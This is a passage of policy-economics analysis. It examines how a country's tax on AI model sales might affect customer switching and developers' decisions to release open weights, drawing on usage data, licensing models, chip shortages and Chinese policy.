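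Usage data make the order look less important. DeepSeek's share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from under 1% in April to 17% in May, after the launch of the cheap V4 models, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). The move to open models was therefore well under way before the order. It continued in June and July, but Z.AI and Moonshot released strong new models in those months, so it is hard to tell how much the order contributed.

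Fable 5's daily use on the gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level in July. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that nine in ten of the teams using it then had not used it before. Fable 5 had been available for only a few days before the order, so most teams had never had a chance to try it. The high share of new teams therefore may not mean that many of the original users had found a replacement.

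Even if the order did drive customers away, it is weak evidence about a 10% price rise. Suppose a company pays $10,000 a month for Fable 5 and would pay up to $12,000. With T's levy, its bill rises to $11,000 and it stays. During the ban, it couldn't buy access at any price. Customers also learned from the order that they could lose access to a model overnight, and a downloaded copy protects them against that. A levy announced a year in advance wouldn't cut off access, so it gives them less reason to pay for a backup.

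In one respect, the episode could understate the effect of a levy, because the ban lasted less than three weeks, hardly long enough to buy and install servers, while a permanent levy would give firms years to prepare. The ban and a levy could also reinforce each other. A bank that bought servers as a backup after the June order has already paid for the hardware, so a later levy could more easily lead it to use them every day.

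The June data in Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) include a price change closer in size to T's levy. The average price customers paid per token for closed frontier models rose by about 12%, yet the four largest American developers still took 95% of spending. Some of the price rise probably came from customers choosing more expensive models rather than paying more for the same one.

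Customers resist higher prices when they have a close substitute. Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash in May at a higher price than Gemini 3.0 Flash. At the end of the month, the older model still accounted for 90% of the tokens customers used on the Flash family, and the new one for 7%. T's levy would apply to both models, so a customer couldn't avoid it by staying on the older one.

### When does releasing a model pay?

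For developers, suppose instead that they can't raise their prices and have to bear the whole levy. A developer that sells access to a closed model gives up most of that profit if it publishes the weights. In return, it may earn more from related products, such as cloud computing, technical support or hosted access to the now-open model. Release pays if

R > P − t × S

where R is the profit from related products after release, P is the profit from selling closed access before the levy, t is the levy's rate and S is the developer's sales in T.

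| | Leading developer | Following developer |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from closed access, before the levy | $500m | $100m |
| Sales in T | $600m | $150m |
| 10% levy | $60m | $15m |
| Profit from closed access, after the levy | $440m | $85m |
| Profit from related products after release | $350m | $90m |
| Choice without the levy | Stay closed | Stay closed |
| Choice with the levy | Stay closed | Release |
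| Rate above which release pays | 25% | 6.7% |

The levy changes the follower's decision because release was already almost as profitable as staying closed. If the follower could pass half the levy on to customers without losing any, it would keep $92.5m and stay closed. It would also stay closed if it sold only $50m in T, because the levy would then cost it only $5m. A developer that publishes its weights gives up closed sales everywhere, so a levy in one country has to be large compared with the developer's worldwide profit to make much difference.

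The result also depends on whether T taxes the related products. If the follower's $90m includes the profit on $60m of hosted access to the open model in T, a $6m levy on that access leaves $84m, which is less than the $85m the follower would earn by staying closed. The levy encourages release only if the developer's taxable sales in T would fall enough afterwards.

If the follower did publish, T would collect less. Suppose a fifth of the follower's $150m of use in T moves to customers' own servers, and rival clouds host the rest at a third of the old price. Taxable sales fall to $40m, and the levy falls from $15m to $4m. The lower price would also encourage more use, and people in countries without any levy could download the weights too. The marginal risk might still be small if similar open models already exist, which is more likely for a follower's model than for a leader's.

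No study appears to measure how a tax affects developers' decisions to release their models. The best available check is whether developers that have opened or closed models were responding to the kind of profit a levy would reduce.

### Why developers have opened their models

Meta could benefit from publishing its Llama models even without a levy, because it made almost no profit from closed access. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in 2024 that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing them didn't undercut its revenue. Meta has since stepped back from open release, as eNCA notes, and did so without an AI levy, although it plans to publish Muse Spark 1.2.

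Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it can earn money when customers rent its machines to run a free Qwen model. It has kept some of its strongest models closed, including Qwen3-Max. This fits the release condition fairly well, since Alibaba can earn more by charging for access to a top model and can use a smaller free one to attract cloud customers. Forlini points out that Nvidia's related product is chips. T's levy doesn't apply to chips or to the rent on bare machines, so it would make release slightly more attractive to both companies.

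DeepSeek's open releases are harder to explain by sales of related products. It launched V4 Flash at 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens. In May it received about 1% of spending on Vercel's gateway, despite its large share of tokens. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that open release was more a cultural choice than a commercial one and helped attract talented people. A 10% levy on such small sales would hardly affect those reasons for releasing models openly.

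Moonshot and Z.AI sell access to models whose weights they also give away. On Vercel's gateway, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 cost customers more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models, and the two companies accounted for over 90% of the growth in spending on open-weight developers in July. According to NeuronFeed, Moonshot began selling access to K3 in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July, so it was the only seller of K3 for less than two weeks.

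Competition from other hosts limits how much a developer can earn after that. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies hosting models on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 90 by late that year. They found that more than 20 of them offered some of the same open models. T taxes hosted sales at the same rate whether the model is open or closed, so the levy gives Moonshot little reason to change its approach.

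A release can also improve a company's reputation with investors. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Fable 5, under a licence that lets businesses use it freely, and advertised it as a model that nobody could withdraw. Z.AI's shares rose by more than 30% the following Monday, according to Gordon. A higher share price makes raising money easier, though it isn't income. Compared with a gain of that size, a 10% levy on sales in one country would be a minor consideration.

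*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats Z.AI's release of its GLM model as a response to the order. The order may have influenced the timing and the advertising, but Z.AI couldn't have trained the model in a day, and it had published earlier GLM models.

The leading closed developers still have much more to lose from releasing their models. Anthropic took 65% of spending on Vercel's gateway in July, while open models were improving quickly. In the example, the leading developer would also be close to releasing its model if cheaper rivals cut its profit by another $90m, but by July there was little sign of that pressure on Anthropic.

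### Paid licences bring back a sale

Some developers publish their weights but charge certain businesses for using them. Stability AI, which makes image models, has let companies with less than $1m of annual revenue use its main models for free and required larger companies to buy a licence. Mistral has published some models for research and sold licences to companies that want to run them commercially.

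A paid licence gives T a payment to tax, unlike a free download. Suppose the engineering firm pays a foreign developer $20,000 a year to run a model on its own server. The firm can use the invoice to report the purchase and pay $2,000 through the same reverse charge that T uses for hosted services. A levy on its $50,000 worth of use would be $5,000, so T recovers 40% of the tax it would lose if the model were free.

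A flat annual fee doesn't rise when the firm uses the model more, though a per-token fee would. T would also depend on developers to find companies that run the model without paying for a licence. If licence fees are taxable but cloud rent isn't, some developers may drop the fee and earn their money by renting out computing instead. Alibaba could do this easily, but a small developer with no cloud business might have nothing else to sell.

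### Chip shortages and Chinese policy

A shortage of computing power can also make developers more willing to release their models' weights. A developer without enough chips to serve its customers can't earn the full profit from a closed model, so it gives up less by letting other companies host it. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers soon after announcing K3. Once the weights were public, cloud companies with spare capacity could serve the customers Moonshot had turned away, though Moonshot would earn nothing from this unless those companies paid for a licence.

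Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that American chip controls may have pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. But chip shortages also make self-hosting less attractive. If the hardware for K3 cost a sixth more, running the model would cost a firm about $100,000 more a year, as much as the levy adds to a $1m hosted bill. Hosting companies would also pay more for chips, but they can keep each chip busier by sharing it among many customers.

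China's government could affect the supply of open models far more than T's levy could. It has encouraged open-source AI, including in its August 2025 national plan for spreading AI through the economy. It also has experience reviewing models before the public can use them. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that public AI services in China must pass a security assessment, and that more than 700 large models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025.

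The export restrictions China proposed in October could turn that support into limits on the most advanced models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had predicted to AFP that if governments considered models as capable as Mythos risky, China wouldn't want them to be open either.

Such limits could shrink T's gap without any change in its tax. If Chinese developers could no longer publish their best weights but could still sell hosted access abroad, T would tax those sales at the border. The copies people in T already had would gradually fall behind newer models. Developers elsewhere might publish more to attract the former users of Chinese open models, so the gap wouldn't necessarily close.

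### Publishing through a foreign affiliate

A developer based in T gains nothing under the present levy by publishing abroad, because a free release is untaxed wherever it happens. That would change if T charged developers for releasing dangerous models. A developer could avoid a $30m charge, for example, by transferring the weights to a subsidiary abroad and having the subsidiary upload them to a hub. The engineering firm could download them the next day.

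T could respond by charging the parent company for releases by any company it controls. The parent still has offices and bank accounts in T, so the tax authority could collect. T could also tax the transfer of the model to the subsidiary. When a company moves a patent to a foreign affiliate, tax authorities commonly treat the transfer as a sale at the price an unrelated buyer would have paid. A closed model that earns $100m a year is worth a lot to such a buyer, even if the subsidiary intends to give it away.

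These rules work only while the developer has something in T to lose. It could move its headquarters and researchers out of T before training its next model, and a foreign developer that has never operated in T could ignore the charge.
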